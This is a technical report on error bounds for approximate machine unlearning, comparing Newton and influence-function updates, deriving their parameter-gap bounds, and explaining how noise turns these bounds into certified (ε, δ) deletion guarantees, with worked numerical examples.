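# Hessian-based and influence-based error bounds for approximate machine unlearning

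## What an unlearning error bound measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training examples no longer influence it. The sure way to do this is to delete the examples and retrain from scratch on the rest. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to bring them close to those that retraining would have produced. An error bound is a proven upper limit on the remaining difference between the edited and retrained weights. Many such bounds use the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves near the trained weights, and influence functions, which use that matrix to estimate how far the weights would move if an example were removed.

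Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people request the erasure of unlawfully processed personal data, and Velli (2024) notes that a regulator can also order the deletion on its own initiative. Deletion orders can cover models as well as data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete the models and algorithms it had derived from users' data. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS's digest of a European Data Protection Board opinion, lists retraining among the measures regulators might impose after unlawful training.

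Retraining can take weeks of computation and cost millions, according to Sekhari and colleagues (2021). *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that developers said retraining a model to erase personal data would be impractical or infeasible and proposed output filters instead, while civil society groups wanted non-compliant models retrained. The dispute remains unresolved. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO told developers to let people exercise their data rights. In a statement reproduced in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, the ICO conceded that current training practices make compliance technically hard.

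When a model has been trained on n examples and m of them must be removed, those m examples are the forget set and the remaining n − m are the retained set. Training again on the retained set alone gives the retrained model, which is the standard for judging any unlearned model. The parameter gap is the Euclidean distance ‖u − r‖, where u is the unlearned model's weights and r is the retrained model's weights.

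Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call this distance the verification error, and they point out what is awkward about it. Measuring it requires r, and anybody who has r can simply use r. It is also a noisy quantity, because rounding in floating-point arithmetic can send two runs with the same data, order and starting weights to different end points. What a data holder needs is a ceiling on ‖u − r‖ that one can compute without ever knowing r. (For neural networks there may be no single r at all, since training can settle in many places. The definitions below assume one minimum.)

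### A bowl with two parameters

Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its loss, the number that measures how badly it fits the retained set, is

L(w₁, w₂) = 5w₁² + ½w₂²

This surface is an elongated bowl with its bottom at (0, 0), so r = (0, 0). Suppose training on all the data, including the forget set, left the model at (0.1, 1), where the retained-set loss is 0.55.

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight. Here it is (10w₁, w₂), which at (0.1, 1) comes to (1, 1). The two slopes are equal, yet the bottom lies ten times farther away along w₂ than along w₁, so a walk straight downhill sets off in the wrong direction. What the gradient leaves out is how quickly each slope changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, supplies it:

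H = [10 0; 0 1]

The Hessian of this bowl has first row (10, 0) and second row (0, 1). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. Each eigenvalue of a Hessian is the curvature along its own direction, here 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. A real model has as many eigenvalues as weights, and their directions are mixtures of many weights, but each eigenvalue is still the curvature along its direction. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 10 for this bowl.

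A second-order Taylor expansion predicts the loss at a nearby point from three things known at the current one, namely height, slope and curvature. For a step d and gradient g,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

The step that minimises the right-hand side is d = −H⁻¹g. For the bowl, this means dividing each slope by its curvature and negating the result, which gives (−0.1, −1). This step reaches r exactly because the bowl is quadratic, so the expansion has no error. Real losses are not quadratic, and most of the derivation of an unlearning bound is concerned with bounding the expansion's error.

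The same bowl also shows how to bound the distance to a minimum whose location is unknown. Suppose an edit stops at a point u where the gradient of the retained-set loss still has length 0.01. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calls this remaining gradient the gradient residual. Computing it takes only u and the retained data. If the residual points along the steep axis, u is 0.001 from the minimum, and if it points along the flat axis, u is 0.01 away. A guarantee has to assume the flat axis, so the distance is at most the length of the residual divided by the smallest curvature. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality as a stopping rule, updating until the residual falls below the smallest curvature times the tolerated distance. If the smallest curvature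 were 0.001 instead of 1, the same residual of 0.01 would allow a distance of up to 10.

### Four constants

A theorem has to cover more than one bowl, so it assumes limits on the loss. Four of them recur.

A loss is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ at all weights. Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and the residual argument above applies with μ as the smallest curvature. A loss is smooth with constant β if no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds β in absolute value at any weights. The bowl has μ = 1 and β = 10.

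The Hessian-Lipschitz constant M limits how fast the curvature changes. The Hessians at two points v and w differ by at most M‖v − w‖ in spectral norm (largest absolute eigenvalue). A quadratic has M = 0. Adding a term w₁³ to the bowl changes the curvature along w₁ to 10 + 6w₁, so M = 6. The Taylor step from w₁ = 0.1 now ends at about 0.0028 instead of zero, and the step from w₁ = 0.05 ends at about 0.0007. Halving the distance reduces the error to roughly a quarter, which is why second-order edits do well when the forget set is small.

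Finally, the gradient bound G caps the length of any single example's gradient. Without it, one extreme example could move the model arbitrarily far from where training on the others would put it. A loss can have both a finite G and a positive μ only if the weights stay in a bounded region, because the gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit away from the minimum. Sekhari and colleagues assume both constants for the same loss, so they need this restriction. Guo and colleagues avoid it by capping only the gradient of the data term, not that of the regulariser (a penalty on large weights). For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, that cap is 1.

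| Symbol | Condition | In the bowl | Letters in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | all Hessian eigenvalues ≥ μ | 1 | λ in Sekhari and colleagues |
| β | all Hessian eigenvalues ≤ β in absolute value | 10 | Shang and colleagues write β for the weights |
| M | Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance | 0, or 6 with the cubic term | M in Sekhari and colleagues; γ plays this part in Guo and colleagues |
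| G | gradient of any one example's loss ≤ G in length | depends on the examples | C in Guo and colleagues; L in Sekhari and colleagues |

The meaning of λ varies between papers. Guo and colleagues and Shang and colleagues use it for the strength of regularisation, Sekhari and colleagues use it for strong convexity, and others use it for eigenvalues or for damping, a constant added to the Hessian's diagonal before inversion. The rest of this report uses the four symbols in the table as defined there, and τ for damping. Papers also differ in whether they sum the loss over examples, as Guo and colleagues do, or average it, as Sekhari and colleagues do. Summing multiplies the residual, μ and β by the number of examples, so a residual of 0.01 can be excellent in one paper and poor in another.

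### Close in weights, in outputs, or in distribution

The first quantity a bound can limit is the distance between the parameters of the unlearned model and those of a model retrained without the deleted data. People who use a model mostly care about its outputs, though, and differences in outputs are less closely tied to parameter distance than they may seem.

Thudi and colleagues defend minimising the parameter gap because other measures shrink with it. A network's output is a continuous function of its weights, so on any finite set of inputs the outputs of u approach those of r as the gap shrinks, and the bound on their difference shrinks in proportion. But the constant of proportionality can be arbitrarily large. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) gives the example f(x) = a·b·x, where shifting b by 0.001 moves the weights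 by 0.001 but moves the output at x = 1 by 0.001a.

This toy case is a weaker objection than it first appears, because with a = 1000 and b = 1 the output changes from 1000 to 1001, or by 0.1 per cent. The objection is stronger for deep networks. Alkhatib and colleagues quote a theorem in which the relative changes in the layers compound, so a 1 per cent change in each of 16 layers allows a 17 per cent change in output, before multiplying by a further factor that also compounds with depth. This is an upper limit, and the output of a given network may change much less. Still, turning a bound on weights into a bound on behaviour requires a constant that relates the two.

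A large parameter gap does not imply that two models behave differently. Thudi and colleagues observe that reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, produces very different weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. They also compared the parameter gap with a membership inference score, which estimates how likely it is that an example was in the training data. Across 27 sets of models with varied training settings, the correlation was −0.29 on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. The experiments covered only small image classifiers from 2021 and one unlearning method, but they give no evidence that either measure can substitute for the other.

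Evaluators therefore measure outputs directly. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one using the distance between their weights at each layer, the distance between their activations on chosen samples, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their output distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). All three measures need the retrained model, so they suit a research benchmark better than a live deletion request.

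Alkhatib and colleagues would drop the retrained model as the standard because it can also produce unwanted output, as when generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that was never in their training data. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but has a statistical guarantee against revealing it to one that never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. This argument is persuasive for harmful content but less so for deletion requests, because there the complaint is about the use of the data, and the retrained model is what the data holder would have had without it.

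Guo and colleagues object to closeness for a different reason, which applies to both weights and outputs. They consider a linear regression on d examples, where example i's input is the i-th basis vector (a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere) and its target is the number i. Only example i affects weight i. If training starts from zero, or penalises large weights, weight i ends up non-zero when example i was in the data and zero when it was not.

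For d = 3, retraining without the third example gives weights of roughly (1, 2, 0). If an approximate edit gives (1, 2, 0.003), its parameters and its prediction on the deleted input each differ from the retrained model's by 0.003, so the edit passes any reasonable test of closeness. But anyone who reads the third weight sees that it is not zero and knows that the example was in the training data. This would still be true if the weight were 0.000003.

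### What ε and δ mean

The way out is to make both models random, so that a third weight of 0.003 could plausibly have come from either. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one, each now a random draw, with the randomness coming from training or from noise that the data holder adds on purpose. Certified unlearning with parameters ε and δ requires, for every set T of possible models,

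Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

Under these inequalities, no property of the released model may be much more probable under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. The factor e^ε is the largest permitted ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small additional allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as a limit on the probability that the ratio fails. With ε = δ = 0 the two distributions coincide, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) equates this case with exact unlearning. In the regression without noise, let T be the set of all models whose third weight is not zero. Then Pr[U ∈ T] = 1 and Pr[R ∈ T] = 0, so the first inequality forces δ ≥ 1, and there is no guarantee, however small the third weight is.

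Suppose an investigator sees one released model and has to decide whether it was ever trained on the forget set. If the investigator's test wrongly flags 5 per cent of retrained models and δ is negligible, it correctly flags at most 5.5 per cent of unlearned models at ε = 0.1, 13.6 per cent at ε = 1, and 95 per cent at ε = 3. The last limit offers almost no protection. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) works directly with this trade-off between false accusations and missed detections, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair.

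The inequalities come from differential privacy, which requires that a training algorithm's output distribution barely change when any one example in the dataset changes. A model trained this way needs no edit after a deletion, so differential privacy implies certified unlearning. Guo and colleagues show that the converse is false with the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not differentially private even though deleting a stored example from it removes that example perfectly. Certified unlearning is therefore a weaker requirement, and it allows more deletions. For convex losses with d weights and n training examples, Sekhari and colleagues can delete on the order of n/d^¼ examples at a fixed loss of accuracy, compared with n/d^½ for methods that rely on differential privacy alone.

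Definitions of unlearning differ in ways that matter when comparing certificates. Guo and colleagues define it for one deleted example, while Sekhari and colleagues define it for any set of up to m examples. They also use different comparison models. Guo and colleagues compare the edited model with the output of the training algorithm, so training must be random. Sekhari and colleagues compare it with the output of their unlearning procedure when run on the retained data with nothing to delete, so the original training can be free of noise.

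An outsider can test a claimed ε by estimating a lower bound on the true value. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train and unlearn repeatedly with different forget sets, guess from each unlearned model which batches were in its forget set, and convert the success rate into a lower bound on ε, with δ set to zero. Certified methods gave very small lower bounds. Using the Hessian in an update is evidently not enough to guarantee this, since uncertified methods, including a Hessian-based edit, often gave values above 50 to 60, where e^ε is so large that the definition excludes almost nothing.

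A small ε means little by itself. Shang and colleagues note that adding enough noise can certify essentially any unlearning method, but makes the model perform worse. The noise must grow in proportion to the proven bound on the parameter gap, so a data holder who wants both a certificate and a usable model needs an update with a provably small gap.

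## Choosing the update: the Newton step, the influence step and the error of each

Most Hessian-based unlearning methods use one of two updates. The Newton step uses the Hessian of the loss on the retained set, while the influence step uses the Hessian of the loss on the whole training set. Using the whole training set avoids inverting a new matrix for every deletion request but introduces an additional error. Both updates come from the same Taylor expansion, and a few lines of algebra give the error of each.

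Let t be the weights from training on all n examples and r, as before, the retrained weights. Because t minimizes the full training loss, the gradients of all n examples at t sum to zero. The retained examples' gradients at t therefore sum to −g, where g is the sum of the m forgotten examples' gradients there, so the data holder can compute the gradient of the retained-set loss at t from the forgotten examples alone.

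A step d away from t changes the retained-set gradient by approximately Ad, where A is the sum of the retained examples' Hessians at t. The retained-set gradient is zero at r, so the step should solve

−g + Ad = 0

The solution, d = A⁻¹g, is the Newton step. The influence step is d = B⁻¹g, where B is the sum of all n Hessians at t.

The influence step has its own derivation, which gives B instead of the A in the equation. If we multiply the forgotten examples' losses by 1 − s and gradually increase s from 0 to 1, the minimum moves along a curve from t to r. At s = 0 every example still counts in full, so the curvature is B and the minimum initially moves at a rate of B⁻¹g per unit of s. The influence step extends that initial rate in a straight line to s = 1. Statisticians have used this extrapolation since the early 1970s, calling it the infinitesimal jackknife.

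### The error of the Newton step

We assume that the constants μ, β, M and G hold for each example's loss, so the summed loss of k examples has curvature between kμ and kβ.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, derive the Newton error by expanding the retained-set gradient around t and evaluating it at r, where it is zero:

0 = −g + A(r − t) + e

The vector e is the error of the expansion. At a distance s from t, each example's Hessian has changed by at most Ms. Adding up these changes over the whole distance from t to r, for all n − m retained examples, gives

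‖e‖ ≤ (n−m) · (M/2) · ‖r − t‖²

The Newton step ends at a point u that satisfies 0 = −g + A(u − t) exactly. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves A(r − u) = −e. Since A stretches every vector by a factor of at least (n−m)μ,

‖u − r‖ ≤ (M/2μ) · ‖r − t‖²

The right-hand side still contains the unknown r. But the residual bound from the bowl example also applies at t, where the retained-set gradient has length ‖g‖, which is at most mG. Dividing by the smallest curvature, (n−m)μ, gives

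‖r − t‖ ≤ mG / (μ(n−m))

and therefore

‖u − r‖ ≤ M m² G² / (2μ³(n−m)²)

The largest curvature β does not appear in the Newton step's error bound. The step divides the slope in each direction by the curvature at t, so high curvature causes no error as long as it stays the same from t to r. On a quadratic loss the step is exact, as it was for the bowl, no matter how many examples are removed, provided the loss on the retained set still has curvature in every direction.

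The smallest curvature μ appears cubed in the bound. One factor comes from converting a gradient into a distance, and two come from the squared distance between t and r. The derivation doesn't use the curvature of the forgotten examples, so μ can be the smallest curvature of the retained set's average loss. Heinzler and colleagues point out that this can be much larger than the curvature the regulariser guarantees for every dataset, and the bound improves by the cube of the ratio.

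In their data, this depends heavily on dimension. They project MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, onto fewer features, and list the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting data matrix as 0.0251 with 15 features and 0.0002 with 50. For logistic regression with a penalty of 0.0001, and with inputs and weights no longer than 1, the smallest curvature by their formula is about 50 times the penalty with 15 features. The bound is divided by the cube of this ratio, so it shrinks by a factor of more than 100,000. With 50 features, the curvature is 1.4 times the penalty and the bound shrinks by a factor of less than three.

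Sekhari and colleagues proved an earlier version of this bound, 2MG²m²/(μ³n²) in the notation used here. Bounding the distance from t to r with the full-data gradient, which is zero at t, gives ‖r − t‖ ≤ mG/(μn), and substituting this into the squared-distance bound gives a quarter of their figure. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves a better test-loss guarantee for the same algorithm without changing the update.

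### What the influence step adds

The influence step has the Newton step's error plus the distance between the two endpoints, which is ‖(A⁻¹ − B⁻¹)g‖. For any two invertible matrices,

A⁻¹ − B⁻¹ = A⁻¹(B − A)B⁻¹

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. Here B − A is the sum of the forgotten examples' Hessians, so its norm is at most mβ. The norm of A⁻¹ is at most 1/((n−m)μ), that of B⁻¹ is at most 1/(nμ), and g is no longer than mG. Multiplying the four limits together gives an added error of at most

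m² β G / (μ² n (n−m))

This term depends on β but not on M. It remains even when the loss is exactly quadratic, because it comes from the forgotten examples' curvature, which B still includes. The β in the formula must also bound the curvature of each forgotten example individually. A bound on the average curvature of the training set is not enough, since one example's curvature can be far larger than the average.

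Both errors shrink with the square of the fraction of examples forgotten, m/n, but if that fraction is fixed, neither shrinks as the dataset grows. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for test loss. The error of the influence estimate is of order (m/n)², while the change it estimates is usually of order m/n, so deleting 1 per cent of the data should leave a relative error of the order of 1 per cent, times a constant that depends on the ratio β/μ and can be large.

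The table gives the values of the bounds for n = 10,000, m = 100, G = 1, M = 0.1 and β = 1. "No update" means releasing t unchanged.

| Guaranteed parameter gap | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.101 | 1.01 |
| Newton step | 0.0051 | 5.1 |
| Influence step | 0.0152 | 6.1 |

With μ = 0.1, the Newton step improves the guarantee by a factor of 20. With μ = 0.01, both updates have a worse guarantee than doing nothing. They may still help, but the theorem no longer shows that they do. The Newton bound is smaller than the no-update bound only if MmG/(2μ²(n−m)) is below 1, which a data holder can check before computing anything else.

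### One weight and ten examples

Suppose a model has a single weight w. Nine retained examples each have loss ½w², which has its minimum at w = 0 and curvature 1. The one forgotten example has loss ½·11(w−1)², which has its minimum at w = 1 and curvature 11.

Training on all ten examples gives the minimum t = 0.55, where the total gradient 9w + 11(w − 1) is zero. Without the forgotten example, the minimum is r = 0. The forgotten example's gradient at t is g = 11 × (0.55 − 1) = −4.95.

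The Newton step divides g by the retained curvature, 9, and moves the weight by −0.55 to exactly 0. The influence step divides g by the total curvature, 20, and moves the weight by −0.2475 to 0.3025. The influence step covers less than half the distance even though every loss here is quadratic and the Taylor expansion therefore has no error.

The formula for the added error gives 0.605 if μ is 1 throughout. With the actual average curvatures, 1 for the retained set and 2 for the full set, it gives 0.3025, which is exactly the error.

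If the forgotten example has curvature 1 instead of 11, training ends at t = 0.1. The Newton step again reaches 0, while the influence step ends at 0.01, leaving 10 per cent of the distance uncovered. The forgotten example also holds 10 per cent of the total curvature. With curvature 11, both figures were 55 per cent. For quadratic losses in one dimension, the fraction of the distance left by the influence step equals the forgotten example's share of the total curvature. With many weights, something similar holds along each direction.

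Gradually turning down the forgotten example's loss reduces the total curvature, so the minimum moves faster as the loss is removed. In the case with curvature 11, its rate rises from 0.2475 per unit of s at the start to 1.22 at the end. A straight-line extrapolation from the start uses only the initial rate and therefore underestimates how far the minimum moves.

A worse problem is that once an example accounts for more than half of the total curvature, the influence step gets smaller as the example's true effect grows. If the forgotten example has a curvature of 81, then t is 0.9 and removing the example should move the weight by 0.9. The influence step moves it by only 0.09, the same distance as when the curvature is 1 and the true change is 0.1.

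### Removing groups of real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested both estimates on real data. They trained regularised logistic regression on five datasets covering hospital readmission, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had 1,800 to 55,000 examples.

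For most of the datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each holding from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. Some groups were random. To make the test harder for influence functions, they formed the others from examples that shared a feature value, clustered together, had similar gradients, or all pushed the loss on a test example in the same direction. Removing one example from such a cluster may change the model little because its neighbours still constrain it, but removing the whole cluster can change the model a lot.

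They then compared estimated and true changes in a test prediction, in the loss on a test example, and in the loss on the removed group. The influence estimates had large absolute and relative errors and were mostly too small, but they ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99.

The Newton estimates were much closer to the true changes than the influence estimates were, though their errors were somewhat larger on the hospital data. The comparison left out the handwritten digits because they would have required too much computation. Koh and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the influence error into the same two parts as above. The distance from the Newton estimate to the truth depends only on third and higher derivatives of the loss, and it was small for these logistic models. The distance from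 the influence estimate to the Newton estimate depends on how much of the curvature is lost when the group is removed, and removing a coherent group can eliminate most of the curvature in some direction. The influence estimate can therefore be very inaccurate even when the loss is close to quadratic and the Newton estimate is accurate.

It is harder to explain why the rankings were preserved. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the loss on the removed group and apart from third-order terms, the Newton estimate lies between the influence estimate and a fixed multiple of it. The multiple is 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²), where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's Hessian and λ is the strength of the regulariser. If σ is 100 times λ, the multiple is 5,151, which allows almost any ranking. The points in their plots nevertheless lay close to a single curve.

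There is no such guarantee for test predictions. They drew 120 training points from two overlapping clouds in 60 dimensions and picked the pairs of points for which the two updates differed most in direction. They then constructed a test input on which the influence and Newton estimates were uncorrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs. They concluded that the high correlations must come from some property of real datasets, but did not identify which one.

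The one-weight example suggests part of an answer. The influence step multiplies each group's effect by the share of curvature that remains after the group is removed. If that share is similar across groups, or falls only moderately as the true effect grows, the groups keep the same order when ranked by estimated effect. The groups in the experiment contained at most a quarter of the examples, but they could account for more than a quarter of the curvature in a particular direction.

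A good ranking is of limited use for unlearning, because a certificate needs a bound on the size of the gap, and estimates that are consistently too small do not provide one. Rankings do help to decide where to spend effort. Kleiman and colleagues use influence scores to drop examples with little estimated effect before unlearning begins, which cuts running time by up to about 50 per cent while keeping accuracy and membership inference results similar. But an example can move the weights a long way in a direction that barely affects the loss on the chosen test examples. A low score on test loss therefore does not bound the parameter gap, and a data holder who needs a bound must still account for the dropped examples.

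### Bounds that need only local curvature

The cubic bound also does not explain why the Newton step does so well in practice, because it needs a μ that holds everywhere. For logistic regression without a regulariser, the curvature falls towards zero as the weights grow, so no such μ exists. With a regulariser, μ is at least λ, but the λ that gives the best test results is usually tiny.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that, for a model with d weights, the best λ shrinks in proportion to d/n. Putting that into the earlier bounds gives an error bound that grows like m²n/d², so collecting more data makes the bound worse even though the actual error shrinks.

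Their replacement requires curvature only near u, the point where the Newton step ends. Suppose the retained-set loss has curvature of at least μ′ at every point within a distance q of u, and let ρ be the length of the gradient residual at u. If ρ/μ′ is less than q, then the loss has a local minimum within ρ/μ′ of u. This is because, along any straight line outward from u, the slope starts at no less than −ρ and rises by at least μ′ per unit of distance. The slope is therefore positive between distances ρ/μ′ and q, so the lowest point in the neighbourhood must lie within ρ/μ′ of u. If the loss is convex, that point is r.

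Rubinstein and Hopkins state the theorem with a bound on ρ derived from the change in the Hessian along the step, but a data holder who still has the retained set can compute ρ directly. The only difficult part is then proving that the curvature stays above μ′ throughout the neighbourhood, which is much easier than proving it for all possible weights. For non-convex losses, the theorem still guarantees a nearby local minimum, but retraining may reach a different one.

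They then apply the theorem to unregularised logistic regression with normally distributed features, assuming that n is much larger than both m² and d². The rates below are both upper and lower bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Random forget set | Worst forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the Newton step | md/n² | (m² + md)/n² |
| Distance between the two steps | (m^(3/2) d^(1/2) + m^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² | (m² + m^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² |

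For random forget sets, dividing the lower entry by the upper one gives √(m/d) + √(d/m). The Newton step's advantage is therefore smallest when the number of deletions m is close to the number of weights d, and it grows as their ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. For a single deletion from a model with 100 weights, the factor is about 10. For the worst forget sets, the advantage disappears once m is much larger than d, because both entries are then of order m²/n².

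This explains the accuracy gap that Koh and colleagues found, at least in a simple model whose features are much tidier than those of spam or hospital records. It does not explain the rankings, because Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse the length of the errors, not their direction.

### What each step costs

The influence step remains popular because it takes little computation. Sekhari and colleagues built their unlearning algorithm on the Newton step. After training, the data holder stores t and the full-data Hessian and doesn't need to keep the training data. People who want their data removed supply it again with their request. The algorithm computes the Hessians of those m examples, subtracts them from the stored Hessian to get A, inverts A and takes the step.

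The stored matrix has d² entries, and each request takes time of order md² + d^ω, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, lies between 2 and 2.38. Neither the storage nor the time per request depends on n, though computing the Hessian initially takes time of order nd². The matrix has 100 million entries for a model with 10,000 weights, which an ordinary computer can hold, but it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

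Even on small models, the Newton step can be slower than retraining. Sekhari and colleagues calculate that retraining by stochastic gradient descent, with access to the data, gives the same test-loss guarantee in less time once m⁵d² exceeds μ⁴n²ε. With a million examples, 100 weights and μ = ε = 1, retraining becomes faster at about 40 deletions. The calculation ignores constants, so the real threshold could be well above or below 40. The threshold falls quickly as μ gets smaller.

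If requests arrive one at a time, the Newton step requires forming and inverting a new matrix for each. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, avoid this by using the infinitesimal jackknife, which inverts the full-data Hessian only once. Each deletion then requires one gradient, computed at the original weights t, and one multiplication by the stored inverse. Removing m examples in sequence takes time of order md², compared with md³ for repeated Newton steps.

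Their bound on the gap, in the notation used here, is

2m²βG/(n²μ²) + m²MG²/(n²μ³)

The first term comes from using the wrong Hessian and the second from the Taylor expansion. Both have the same form as the terms derived above, but their constants are about twice as large.

In one experiment they trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and deleted 5,000 examples in sequence, about 40 per cent of the data. The influence step was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the Newton step, with very little loss of test accuracy. The experiment measured running time and accuracy but not the parameter gap. By the rule from the one-weight example, deleting 40 per cent of the data at random should leave the influence step roughly 40 per cent short. When the forgotten examples resemble the retained ones, t and r classify test images almost equally well,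 so good accuracy is not evidence that the step reached r.

Their method also handles regularisers with a kink, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, for which a plain Taylor expansion fails. It takes the influence step using the Hessian of the smooth part of the loss, then solves a small optimisation problem that restores the effect of the regulariser.

Suriyakumar and Wilson also point out that none of these theorems accounts for how λ is chosen. Practitioners usually choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best, so the forgotten examples influence the choice. Full retraining would repeat the choice without them and might arrive at a different λ, and so at a different r. The bounds above compare u only with the model retrained at the old λ.

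### Rescaling the influence step

If the influence step falls short by a known fraction, as in the one-weight example, the data holder can lengthen it with little extra computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, do this separately for each forgotten example. They compute the Newton step for removing that example alone, then add up the steps over the forget set.

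For logistic regression and similar models this needs no extra matrix inversion. An example with input x has a Hessian of the form c·xxᵀ, where c is a number, and its gradient is a multiple of x. Let h = c·xᵀB⁻¹x, a quantity that statisticians call the example's leverage. Removing the example changes the Hessian from B to B − c·xxᵀ, and

(B − c·xxᵀ) B⁻¹x = (1 − h)x

so dividing the influence step by 1 − h gives the single-example Newton step exactly. In the example with curvature 11, h is 0.55. Dividing −0.2475 by 0.45 gives −0.55, and the weight reaches 0.

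The correction matters most in high dimensions. Without a regulariser, the examples' leverages add up to d, so their average is d/n. A typical influence step is therefore 1 per cent too short with 100 examples per weight, and 50 per cent too short with two.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five datasets of images, emails and sound recordings, removing 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training examples. They trained logistic regression on fixed numerical representations of the data with 512 to 3,294 features. Plain influence typically underestimated the effect of a removal, while the rescaled version agreed with the Newton step and with retraining in nearly every case and required negligible extra computation. The plain and rescaled versions gave similar estimates when examples far outnumbered features or when regularisation was strong.

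Adding up single-example steps ignores the joint effect of the forgotten examples. Suppose the one-weight model has two identical forgotten examples, each with curvature 11, instead of one. Training ends with the weight at 0.710. The Newton step moves it to 0, the influence step only to 0.504, and the rescaled step only to 0.390. Each single-example correction is computed as if the other copy were still in the training set, where its curvature limits how far the weight moves. The theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* rules out such cases by assuming that different examples contribute curvature in nearly separate directions. That is plausible for random examples in high dimensions, but less so for a deletion request that covers many near-identical photographs of one person.

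Large random forget sets cause a milder version of the problem, since removing a tenth of the data removes about a tenth of the curvature in every direction. In the later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore also multiply the summed correction by n/(n−m). For logistic regression with normally distributed features, they prove that this doubly rescaled step is as close to the Newton step, up to logarithmic factors, as the Newton step is to the retrained model. On both synthetic data with 65,536 examples and 512 features and film reviews, it was substantially more accurate than plain or singly rescaled influence, especially for large removals.

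## From an error bound to a certificate

The error bounds above determine how much random noise a certificate requires to hide the remaining difference between the unlearned and the retrained model. A data holder can add this noise to the loss before training or to the weights after each deletion.

### Noise in the training loss

Guo and colleagues put the noise into the loss. Their method covers linear models, such as logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. Before training, the data holder draws a random vector b with one entry per weight, each from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training then minimises

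L(w) + bᵀw

where L is the usual loss, summed over the examples and including the penalty. The extra term tilts the loss surface in a random direction, which moves the minimum by a random amount.

When a deletion request arrives, the data holder computes the Newton step and an upper bound on the gradient residual it will leave, then adds this bound to a running total that starts at zero. If the total is at most σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), the data holder takes the step and releases the new weights. Otherwise, the data holder retrains from scratch on the retained set with a new b and resets the total to zero.

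To see why this hides the deletion, suppose the unlearned weights u leave a residual v, meaning that the gradient of the untilted retained-set loss at u, plus b, equals v. With a tilt of b − v instead of b, the gradient of the tilted loss at u would be zero, so u is exactly the model that retraining would have produced with that tilt. An observer who sees u doesn't know the tilt and can only judge how likely b − v is as a random draw. If v is short compared with σ, b − v is almost as likely as b. Guo and colleagues show that for residuals of length up to σε/c, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, except with probability δ.

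The same argument justifies the running total. The point u exactly minimizes a loss with a slightly different tilt, so the next Newton step also starts from an exact minimum, and its residual adds to the earlier ones.

One step in the proof treats the residual and b as independent, but the residual depends on the trained weights, which depend on b. For least-squares regression this doesn't matter, because the Newton step leaves no residual. For logistic regression the effect is probably small on large datasets, but the proof does not bound it.

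### Two bounds on the residual

The Newton step s leaves a residual because the Hessian changes along the way. Guo and colleagues assume inputs of length at most 1 and use γ for the rate at which the second derivative of one example's loss can change. Each retained example's Hessian then changes by at most γ‖s‖ over the step, so for one deletion

‖v‖ ≤ γ(n−1)‖s‖²

The step divides a gradient by a curvature. The gradient has length at most 2C, with C from the forgotten example's data term and another C from its share of the penalty. The curvature is at least λ(n−1), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Substituting these limits gives the worst-case bound:

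‖v‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n−1))

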